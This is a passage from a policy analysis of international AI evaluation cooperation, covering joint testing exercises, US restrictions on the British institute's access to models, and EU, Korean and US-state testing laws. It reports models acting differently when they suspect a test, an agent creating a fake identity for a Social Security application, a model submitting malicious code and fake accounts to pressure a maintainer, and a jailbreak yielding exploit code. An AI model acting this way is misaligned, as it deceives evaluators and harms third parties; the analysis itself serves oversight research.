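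The larger model passed 46% of the tasks on average and the smaller one 23%. These averages are hard to interpret because an agent passed a malicious task by refusing it, but failed an innocent one if it refused or could not work the tools. In English, about 30% of innocent tasks failed in execution. Incompetence could also make an agent look safe. Both models resisted hidden malicious instructions better in Farsi than in English. The Canadian reviewers attributed this to the models being worse at following such instructions in Farsi, and expected the agents to become less safe in Farsi as they got better at the language.

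The two AI models that graded the agents did worse than the grader in the February exercise. Depending on the language, one disagreed with human reviewers on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%. People also disagreed with each other, for example about whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name.

For the hacking tests, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office first ran two openly released models, labelled E and F, under the same settings, giving each model ten attempts at every puzzle. The institutes then changed one setting at a time. Rewording the instructions or removing a tool had no significant effect, and the models solved almost no additional puzzles when the limit of 2.5 million tokens was doubled. Making the choice of words more random lowered Model E's scores but not Model F's, although the report's closing list of findings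 swaps the two models.

The choice of puzzles mattered far more than any setting. Model E succeeded in about 68% of its attempts on a set called Intercode but 11% on the harder Cybench. For Model F, the rates were about 57% and 8%. A law that barred any model succeeding in more than half of its attempts would ban both models if the regulator used Intercode, but neither if it used Cybench.

Some failures had little to do with the models. One puzzle's instructions misnamed a file, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of technical faults, such as missing files or lost connections, in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's. A more capable model might have worked around these faults. But a developer facing a ban would have good grounds to contest such a result, as would a government that thought a foreign institute had let a dangerous model pass.

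### When a model suspects a test

Using the same test settings does not guarantee comparable results if a model changes its behaviour when it suspects a test. Suppose a model refuses harmful requests 95% of the time when it suspects a test and 70% of the time otherwise. It suspects a test in 80% of tasks in one institute's crude simulation, but in only 20% of tasks in another's more realistic one. The institutes will measure refusal rates of 90% and 75% for the same model, even if they use the same prompts, token limits and grading rules.

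They could remove this gap by using the same simulation. But if both chose the crude one, both would report 90%, when the rate in ordinary use is 70%. Mutual recognition would then spread the error, because governments that accepted the result would have no independent test to check it against.

A model can also behave worse because it suspects it is being tested. In the July 2025 exercise, one agent created a fake identity and used it to apply for a US Social Security number, while describing the task as a simulation and advising the user to act responsibly. The reviewers found at least seven cases in English in which agents seemed to detect that they were in a simulation. Because suspicion can improve or worsen behaviour, testers cannot correct for it by adjusting results by a fixed amount.

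NAAIMES therefore tells evaluators to report any sign in a model's output that it suspects a test, and to discuss how this might affect the result. But a model may suspect a test without showing it in its output, and the network's members still regard measuring this as an open research problem. More realistic tasks help, but each institute has to build and maintain them, and they may not work on the next model.

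### Who ran the tests

Adan and colleagues recorded what each institute did in the three exercises. They have 29 records for the ten members because the United States did not take part in the third exercise. Singapore and Britain led all three, joined by the United States in the pilot and Japan in February 2025. In every exercise, the institutes that led also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results.

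The number of institutes running models has grown with each joint test, from three in the pilot to four in February 2025 and six in July. The EU's AI Office only contributed to discussions and analysis in February but ran hacking tests in July (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025). This is modest evidence that joint work builds institutes' ability to run tests, which matters because a government is more likely to trust a foreign institute that tests well.

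There is no documented case of Kenya or Canada running the models. Kenya's staff wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the July exercise, but Singapore's institute ran them and supplied the scoring framework. Canada's staff translated prompts, reviewed answers and analysed results. Canada is a rich country, so a lack of money alone probably does not explain the pattern. The AI graders in July were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya reviewed the Kiswahili answers but had little control over the grading method.

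Adan and colleagues worked only from public documents, which may describe the leading institutes' work more fully than other members' contributions. The pilot report names only its three leads, so the other seven members' roles in it are unknown. An institute may have run models even where the records list no run. The records also do not show whether Kenya and Canada wanted to run models but lacked the means, or agreed to specialise in other work.

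If the records are roughly right, the institutes that would gain most from mutual recognition would also be least able to check the results they accepted.

The United States kept some influence over the joint work even though it did not take part in the third exercise. The testers used CAISI's version of Cybench, and American representatives attended the July 2025 meeting in Vancouver where the network presented the results, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources. CAISI hosted the members in San Diego that December and has said it will continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network.

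### From consensus to guidance

In February 2026, the members published the eight points they had agreed in San Diego, in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Most are good practice in any science. For example, evaluators should decide on a test's purpose in advance, describe their methods so that others can repeat the test, and estimate how uncertain the result is. They should also consider how safeguards work in different languages and cultures.

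The members left five questions open: what to prioritise when money and staff are short, how much to disclose about tests of dangerous abilities, how flexible report templates should be, how to test a complete AI system and not only the model inside it, and whether evaluators should use risk models. A risk model is an account of how a measured ability could lead to real harm. A law with a pass mark needs such an account to justify, for example, barring the sale of a model that completes 50% of attacks while allowing the sale of one that completes 40%.

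The guidance of July 2026 is more practical. The members wrote it for third-party evaluators, organisations that test models for governments and businesses. They tell evaluators to define exactly what they want to measure and then pick an existing test that suits the purpose. The test should not be so easy that all strong models score alike, and evaluators should consider whether the questions might have been in the model's training data.

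Much of the advice is about measuring fairly what a model can do. Evaluators may improve their prompts over several rounds, but not on the questions used for the final score, because that would inflate the score. As a rule of thumb, they can explore with two to five questions, use 70% to 80% of the set for tuning, and leave the remaining 20% to 30% untouched until the end. They should also compare an AI grader's grades with human ones on a sample, keep complete logs, and look for cheating, such as a model searching for the answers online.

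Several of these instructions would have helped in the joint exercises, but a regulator would need much more. The guidance leaves out tests of safeguards and of how a model tends to behave. It also omits most of the problems specific to testing agents, although the members had run a large exercise on agents a year earlier. *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, points out that the guidance does not cover how to interpret results either.

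The members have not settled whether evaluators with little money may use cheaper versions of a test, or which checks those evaluators should drop first. The guidance is not binding. It builds on an American draft that CAISI published to encourage "voluntary adoption" of common practices.

UK AISI summarises papers by three institutes on some of the open questions. Singapore's institute wrote about testing complete systems. The Canadian institute's paper, *What information should AI evaluators share?* (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada), argued for openness about methods, except for material such as test questions on biological or chemical weapons. The French institute advised evaluators with limited resources to first establish which decision a test will inform and what result would change that decision. The network's joint exercises were trials of testing methods, so they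 had no such decision to inform.

### Britain and Canada

On 13 October 2026 Britain and Canada renewed an AI partnership they had announced in May 2024. According to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), they will work on interoperable standards "to enable recognition and broad uptake of appropriate AI security practices". This is the closest any of the institutes' joint outputs comes to mutual recognition, but the wording is vague. It refers to recognising practices, and neither government has promised to accept the other's test results or skip its own tests.

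The two governments will regularly exchange information about frontier models, risks and evaluation methods, but have only agreed to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. Coordinated tests would be a change for Canada's institute if it has never run models in a joint exercise.

The governments also plan to share sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. Six of the network's ten members do not belong to it. Governments' preference for an established security alliance for their most sensitive information is consistent with Hoffmann's argument. If governments share the most important findings about dangerous abilities this way, the wider network may end up with good common methods for the less important tests.

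### More authority or more research

None of the joint work has yet gone beyond the second of the six steps of authority:

| Output | Step | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | 2, in part | Three institutes used the same questions but not always the same instructions |
| Languages and cybersecurity, February 2025 | 2 | Members agreed on common tests, and Japan and Australia repeated some of Singapore's runs |
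| AI agents, July 2025 | 2 | Three institutes ran the same hacking tests under the same starting settings |
| Statement of February 2026 | 1 | Members agreed on principles, without a common test |
| Guidance of July 2026 | 1 | Members gave advice that could make later tests easier to compare |
| Partnership between Britain and Canada | 1 | The governments will exchange methods, and recognition is only an aim |

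The February 2025 exercise did contain something like mutual recognition, because most members worked from answers that Singapore's institute had generated, without repeating its runs. But trusting those answers carried little risk, because no government based a decision on the results and an error would have embarrassed the testers without harming anyone.

The institutes have responded to measurement problems with more research. They followed the pilot with common software, and the February exercise with a second AI grader and more detailed human reviews. When they dropped "safety" from the network's name in December 2025, they promised to "re-double their shared focus" on the science of measurement, in the words of the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. In their joint reports, statement and guidance, they have not asked for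 a legal right to test models, a permanent staff or a body to settle disagreements over scores.

This looks like encapsulation so far, although public documents don't reliably show what officials want. An institute head who thought the network needed more power would probably tell a minister privately. Neofunctionalists could also reply that nothing yet depends on the scores. Singapore's low mathematics result didn't keep any product off the market, so no company had a reason to demand an independent body to settle disputes over scores.

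The choice of models also helped the institutes avoid questions of authority. Developers had already published the weights of Llama 3.1, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, and the institutes reported no tests of unreleased models in any of the three exercises. So they could do nearly all of this work without the access that developers and governments are most likely to refuse.

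## How governments control the institutes and their access to models

Institutes must get unreleased models from developers to test them, and in 2026 the American government repeatedly intervened over who could have such models. Governments also decide what the institutes work on. In 2025 the word "safety" disappeared from the names of the British institute, the American institute and the network.

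### New names and mandates

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The institute would concentrate on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle said this focus would protect citizens and that the institute's work would not change. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, objected to the exclusion of bias. Other critics noted that three days earlier Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign a declaration at the Paris AI summit, and they suspected the government of trying to please President Trump's new administration. But the institute had already concentrated on dangerous abilities, so the renaming probably changed its research less than critics feared.

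The American change went further. On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI and complained that people had used national security as a pretext for regulation. CAISI would test for demonstrable risks, such as hacking and biological weapons, look for threats from foreign AI, and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments. Critics saw a retreat from safety in favour of industry. An institute told to resist foreign rules is unlikely to advocate turning common tests into binding ones abroad. CAISI did not take part in the network's third exercise, held a month after the change.

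American testing nevertheless expanded within a year. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and the government had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Officials wanted to understand the security implications of powerful models before companies released them. The administration had dropped the word "safety", but it now wanted more testing for national security, and that purpose did not require it to share the models or the results with anyone abroad.

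When the network changed its name in December 2025, the UK government attributed the change to "evolving priorities" and the pace of AI development. Adam Beaumont, then interim director of the British institute, argued that evaluation had to be global because developers deploy AI globally. A sceptic could argue that governments had reduced a safety mission to measurement, which they could agree on while disagreeing about regulation. The neutral name may also have helped to keep the Americans involved, since their own institute had dropped the "AI safety" name six months earlier. Both interpretations fit Schmitter's account of encapsulation.

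### American limits on foreign access

Britain's institute began 2026 with unusually good access to models. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos but withheld it from the public because of its hacking ability. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing. It published its findings six days after the announcement. Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, said other countries were "extremely interested" in learning from the institute, and Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) described plans to work with France, Germany and Canada. Britain had something to offer them largely because Anthropic, an American company, had chosen to share its model.

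On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of its next model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later Lutnick ordered the company to suspend access for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside of the United States". *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the London defence think tank RUSI, points out that this included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

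The order followed a disagreement over how to judge a test. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and the model had then identified several software flaws and written code to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that much weaker models could do the same, so the method had not unlocked any exceptional hacking ability. Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocked the method in over 99% of cases but refused more harmless requests. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

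The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored general access the next day, after 19 days without it. On 26 June, selected American organisations had received permission to use Mythos 5 again, but Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over access for the remaining domestic and international partners. The British institute had Mythos 5 by July, when it was running cybersecurity tests on it.

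Anthropic concluded that developers and governments needed a common way to rate jailbreaks, which are methods of bypassing a model's safeguards. It began to draft a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, based on four criteria: how much ability a jailbreak unlocks, how many tasks it works for, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. Anthropic also called for strong regulation that applied equally to all frontier developers and for a "durable, transparent process" when governments intervene in releases.

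This is close to the pressure Haas described. A company had lost access to its customers over a measurement dispute, and it responded by asking for common standards and binding rules. But it took these requests mainly to Washington and other companies, so they did little for the international network. It promised the American government earlier access to models, along with staff and computing power for its testing, and mentioned global coordination only as a hope for later.

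OpenAI had a similar experience. In late June the White House asked it to release GPT-5.6 only to a few government-approved partners (Gold, *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*). OpenAI agreed, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model" (Axios, *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). In July two unnamed sources told CNBC that the government now had to approve the companies' partner lists. The White House called participation voluntary (Constantin, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, 2026).

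### September 2026: the White House request

On 1 September Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and gave limited access to Mythos 5.1, which AWS (2026) described as the same underlying model as Fable 5.1 with its full cyber and biological capabilities. Anthropic said that only a set of American organisations had access to Mythos 5.1 and that the company was working with the government to include foreign partners. By 9 September the British press was reporting that Anthropic had not given Mythos 5.1 to Britain's institute before release. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) noted that this had never happened before with an Anthropic model.

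The Cabinet Office responded only that the institute continued to work closely with companies, including Anthropic. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reported that the institute had meanwhile tested OpenAI's Astra, released on 3 September. OpenAI rated Astra's hacking ability as "critical", so at this point the United States was not keeping every dangerous model from British testers.

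On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. President Trump met Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, at the United Nations the same day. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from the British institute until American officials had reviewed them. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) attributed Politico's report to a senior administration official and another person familiar with the matter.

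The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. The official told Politico that the United States wanted to secure its own systems before partners received the models, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model "because they're American companies". *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) says that a British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg on 25 September. The director of Britain's institute, Henry de Zoete, had acknowledged that it lacked access to Anthropic's model. Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment.

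Unnamed officials in both governments had therefore confirmed the request, but nobody published its text or date, so Anthropic's reason for withholding Mythos 5.1 remains somewhat uncertain. Butcher (2026) wrote in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that the White House had ordered companies to stop sharing models and that this prompted Anthropic's decision. That can be true only if the order came before the release on 1 September, which is plausible given Anthropic's statement that it was working with the government. Astra is harder to explain if the policy covered every new frontier model, unless American officials had already finished reviewing it.

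It is also unclear how many models the companies withheld. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) describes the launches of 22 September as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. But Stan, summarising Politico, identifies only Mythos 5.1 as withheld.

The September request was probably not an order. Politico described it as a request, whereas Lutnick's June letter was a formal export control directive, and no evidence has emerged that refusing the September request would have been illegal. But Anthropic had recently lost 19 days of access to its newest models, so it had good reason to take an informal request seriously.

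### October 2026: the reversal

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had restored the institute's access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The newspaper credited behind-the-scenes lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. Representatives of Trump and the two companies in the dispute did not immediately respond to questions from Reuters, according to its report in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

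The British government confirmed the outcome publicly on 12 October. Narayan said Britain had worked closely with the United States to keep its access and that he was "very confident" the institute could test the latest models. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he told Bloomberg that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

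Better evidence came on 2 December, when UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported findings from the institute's tests of models before their release. The models included a pre-release version of Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Anthropic had released Mythos 5.2 by 11 November, so the institute must have received the pre-release version within about a month of the reversal.

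The 17-day interruption that Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe matches the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. The interruption was 40 days if counted from the release of Mythos 5.1. Neither figure is certain, because the government does not usually disclose which models the institute has. In January 2026 a member of parliament asked about early access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta, and Narayan replied that the government gave no "running commentary" on testing (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). Without the leaks, the public might not have learned of the September request.

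The reason for the reversal is uncertain too. The Telegraph emphasised Narayan's lobbying, while Narayan credited a recent summit of ministers and technology executives hosted by King Charles. Reuters saw a softer American attitude to international safety work. The administration was also becoming more willing to supervise AI at home, as Trump's new AI task force had said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents. Or American officials may simply have finished securing their systems, the stated purpose of the delay. More than one of these explanations could be right, and the White House has not publicly said which are.

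During the institute's tests in July, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. UK AISI (2026) later investigated and found that this caused no real-world harm. The incident might have worried American officials, but the official who defended the September request to Politico gave a different reason, and there is no public evidence that it influenced the decision.

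### What the interruption implies for each theory

The critics' main prediction was that governments would suspend cooperation when it touched security and resume it on their own terms, and it held up well. The White House interrupted the access to models of the network's best-equipped institute without a treaty, a vote or, apparently, a legal order. Britain coordinates the network but resolved the dispute directly with Washington, and the other members played no visible part.

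Neofunctionalists can cite how quickly the institute regained access. Its three years of work had given Britain something to defend, and a minister worked to defend it. If American officials valued the institute's findings, they had a reason to give way. But businesses that lose from interrupted cooperation are central to Haas's account, and the companies did not publicly press for the institute's access. British officials did much of the known lobbying, which is closer to Lindberg's emphasis on civil servants and ministers.

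The October settlement left Britain's access to models dependent on American goodwill, as it had been in August. Narayan's caution suggests that he understood this weakness. If Britain had concluded from September that it needed a guaranteed right to test models, that would have been the start of spillover in Lindberg's sense. Schmitter would call the actual outcome encapsulation, since the governments responded to a crisis without changing the existing arrangement much.

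A single episode between two close allies is too little evidence to predict how a longer dispute would affect the network. Kenya or South Korea would probably have found it harder to get an American decision reversed, because neither has Britain's intelligence relationship with the United States or an institute that developers routinely ask for help.

### Intelligence agencies and private evaluators

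Governments have other ways to share what they learn about dangerous models. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and defence scientists work closely with the AI Security Institute, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. In Washington, the National Cyber Director's office briefed AI companies on a planned order that would give intelligence agencies a role in reviewing models (Schwartz and Palazzolo, *White House Briefs AI Companies on Plan to Review Models Before Release*). Britain and Canada also intend to share sensitive reports through the Five Eyes alliance.

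The companies used such official channels for a highly sensitive finding. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026) announced that unreleased models had helped the two companies find weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the American government first and withheld the details from the public. The United States briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (The Record, December 2026).

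Secrecy was reasonable here because publishing the methods could have helped attackers before anyone replaced the vulnerable systems. But if governments regularly keep their most serious findings secret, some members of the AI network will know more than others about the risks they are supposed to measure together. An official who knows of a serious weakness may be unable to explain to foreign colleagues why a particular test matters.

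Developers can also give private evaluators access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic said it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI described agreements with METR and three other organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). These organisations publish independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the documentation for Mythos 5.2 included a METR report on the model's capabilities.

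Six people inside a company may see more than a government team that receives a finished model for a few weeks, such as how staff respond to a worrying result. These contracts might also reduce pressure for a public right of inspection, because a company can point out that outsiders already examine its models. But METR cannot fine a developer or delay a release, and the company chooses whom to invite and sets the limits. The American government can restrict foreign access to a model, so it could presumably also restrict access by a private evaluator's foreign staff.

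### Voluntary access and a right to inspect

In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech given on 12 October, Narayan (2026) compared UK AISI to the factory inspectorate that Britain created in 1833. Earlier laws had done little for children in the mills because the state could not enforce them, so it appointed four inspectors for thousands of mills. The comparison is a good argument for technical expertise, and the institute now has more than a hundred specialists. But the inspectors could enter a mill without the owner's permission, whereas UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes the institute's work with Anthropic and OpenAI as "voluntary".

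In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, accountability means that an overseer can see what an organisation does, require it to justify its conduct and impose consequences if the justification is inadequate. The paper rates the US Food and Drug Administration's supervision of AI medical devices as strong on accountability, partly because the agency can order recalls and withdraw permission to sell a device. The ratings are one analyst's judgement, but the agency clearly has powers that Britain's institute lacks under voluntary testing. The institute can see a model only while the developer agrees to show it, and it can publish a critical report, but it cannot demand an explanation or stop a sale.

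| Form of access | Who can interrupt it | What refusal costs the developer or government |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary agreement with an institute | The developer, or its home government | Bad publicity and perhaps worse relations with officials |
| Contract with a private evaluator | The developer, within the terms of the contract | Criticism, and possibly a breach of contract |
| Right of inspection in national law | The legislature that granted it, or a foreign government whose orders conflict with it | Fines or loss of the national market |
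| Right of inspection under a treaty | The government that accepted inspection, by breaking or leaving the treaty | Diplomatic pressure or sanctions |

A legal right does not guarantee access. States without nuclear weapons that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty must accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, but North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors at the end of 2002 and announced its withdrawal from the treaty two weeks later. Other governments still knew that it had broken an obligation, and the agency could report the breach to the UN Security Council. Anthropic broke no comparable obligation by withholding Mythos 5.1, so Britain had no legal right to enforce.

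Voluntary access has some advantages. A developer that trusts an institute may give it more than a law would specify, such as help from its engineers or a model without safeguards. A company compelled by law might hand over only what the statute required and have its lawyers check every answer. Under a voluntary arrangement, the institute can also change its requests as models change, without waiting for new legislation. These benefits are considerable in ordinary times but least dependable when a model is so capable that its home government wants to keep it secret.

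Under a British law requiring tests before sale, refusing access would mean losing British sales, but the law could not oblige the US government to let a model leave the country. If a US export order prohibited sharing a model that British law required the developer to submit, the developer would have to break one of the laws or keep the model off the British market, and it would probably give up the British sales. Britain could then stop its own companies from buying the untested model, but its institute would still not know what the model could do in the hands of others. Only an agreement that bound the United States could secure the institute's access.

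## Where laws already require model testing

Unlike Britain, the European Union has a legal right to inspect AI models. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand access to a developer's model, test it, fine the developer and order the model off the European market. These powers come from the AI Act, which the EU adopted through its ordinary legislative process. Similar laws could make the institutes' shared methods binding without a new international body, if legislators or regulators refer to those methods.

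### The European duty to test

The AI Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable models, whose effects could harm public health, safety or society on a large scale. The Act presumes this risk in any model whose training took more than 10^25 computing operations, and the Commission can designate others. The experts who drafted the accompanying code of practice assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, according to a statement on the Future of Life Institute's website, a nonprofit that follows the Act closely. The Act covers any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), so the duties also apply to developers based abroad.

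Article 55 requires these developers to evaluate their models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" and to look for weaknesses by attacking the models. The Act does not list the protocols, so the institutes' guidance could help define them.

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is the main source of detail for now. Developers that sign the code must assess a model fully before putting it on the market. They must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is no riskier than one they have already assessed or they cannot find anyone qualified. The code suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations. Developers then report the results to the European AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. They include an account of how they ran each test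 and at least five random samples of the model's answers.

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories of the EU's Code of Practice. Meta declined to sign in July 2025, but the AI Act still binds it. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers may show they comply in other ways. Signing the code is not conclusive proof of compliance.

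Under the code, each developer defines its own levels of risk, explains why it considers them acceptable and decides whether to release the model. The AI Office can challenge that reasoning, but because the code sets no common pass mark, two developers could lawfully choose different limits for the same ability.

### The Commission's powers in December 2026

Amendments to the Act in July 2026 postponed some other rules. Those for "high-risk" AI systems, such as systems that screen job applicants, now take effect in December 2027 and August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The powers over general-purpose models still took effect on 2 August 2026, although developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

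The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), notes that the Commission has exclusive competence over general-purpose models. The 27 member states have therefore delegated supervision of these models to a common authority, which is the last of the six steps. They could do so because, as with aviation safety, they already had a common legislature, executive and court.

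The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the rules for inspections. The Commission can ask for a model's source code and weights, and for as much access as the developer gives its own employees. It can make the developer switch off any logging that would reveal what the testers did. It may appoint outside experts after checking whether they had contracts with AI developers, going back at least 12 months. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and the developer appears to have broken the law.

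The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million. For a developer with a turnover of €200 million, 3% would be €6 million, so the maximum would be €15 million.

The Commission has used these powers cautiously. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it says it prefers technical discussions with developers and would turn to formal powers if those fail. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received one, according to *AI companies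 get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026).

On 11 September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesperson told journalists that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By late November it had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about safety incidents, but had apparently not announced a compulsory test or a fine. In an open letter, civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged the EU to move on to evaluations, market removal and fines, and warned that the most demanding duties still depend on what developers declare about themselves (summarised in Uuk (2026), *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

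A shortage of testers may explain some of the caution. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the unit responsible for evaluations had 36 staff when the powers took effect. The amending law requires the Commission to give the AI Office adequate staff and money, but does not override the EU's normal budget process. *From Code to Compliance*, an analysis by the think tank interface, was right that the code's success would depend on political will and the capacity to enforce it.

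Still, the legal right has changed the Commission's position. Earlier in 2026 the Commission, like the British institute, needed companies' consent to access their models. OpenAI offered access to a new model, but "four to five meetings" with Anthropic about Mythos did not produce a similar offer (The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI*). A spokesperson then said that once the powers began in August, the Commission would make sure it got any access it needed (IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*).

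That promise is legally limited because the duties in Article 55 apply only to companies that place models on the European market. If a developer gives a model only to American organisations, as Anthropic at first did with Mythos 5.1, it can argue that the Act does not apply. The Commission's power is therefore weakest over models that a foreign government has persuaded a company not to release abroad. But a developer that later wants European customers will have to undergo the inspection, and Europe is a much larger market to give up than Britain.

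### A network member that can impose fines

The AI Office also represents the EU in the institutes' network. With Britain, it coordinated the members' joint statement on risk assessment, according to the European Commission. One of the statement's six principles was that others should be able to reproduce an assessment. The same office therefore helps to write such principles and decides whether a developer's tests were good enough.

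This means shared methods can be used directly in enforcement. If the network agrees on a better way to test AI agents, the AI Office can use it in its own evaluations or ask developers why they did not use it, and no other member has to change its law. The AI Office can act on a good method almost at once, whereas some of the Joint Aviation Authorities' codes took about twenty years to be adopted into European law.

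Under the code of practice, developers listing the risks a model might pose must take account of relevant information from bodies "such as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes", provided that the AI Office has endorsed the source for this purpose. The reference covers the identification of risks, not the choice of tests. The critics of neofunctionalism expected governments to use shared work in this way while keeping control of the decision.

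The AI Office's double role might also make the network more cautious. CAISI, whose mandate includes resisting burdensome foreign rules, could be reluctant to agree that a particular method is essential if the Commission might later fine an American company for not using it. A vague recommendation would be safer for CAISI but much less useful to the AI Office. The Act also requires the Commission to protect trade secrets, so it can share what it learns about methods more easily than what it learns about a particular model.

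### South Korea and the American states

South Korea is the other network member with a national law on frontier models. Its AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires developers to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the life of a model whose training took at least 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. They must report the results to the science ministry, which can investigate and order corrections. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The fine is too small to matter much to a large developer, though it might worry about its reputation in South Korea.

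The Korean law also provides for an AI safety institute, whose tasks include international cooperation and research on evaluation methods. The institute could bring the network's methods into the ministry's guidance without itself having the power to punish developers.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on 1 January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, use outside evaluators and take account of national and international standards. They must summarise their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. If a developer breaks its own framework, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The law therefore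 makes a company's testing promises enforceable, but the state does not choose the tests and has no general right to run them.

New York's RAISE Act is similar. Legislators first voted to ban the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but dropped the ban in negotiations with the governor. Both states, like South Korea, use a threshold of 10^26 operations. If better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with less computing power, some frontier models will fall outside these laws. The EU is more flexible because the Commission can designate a model below its threshold.

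| Law or framework | What developers must do | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Evaluate models with systemic risk and give the Commission access on demand | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | In force and enforceable |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Assess and reduce risks, and report to the ministry | 30 million won | In force, with an initial period without fines |
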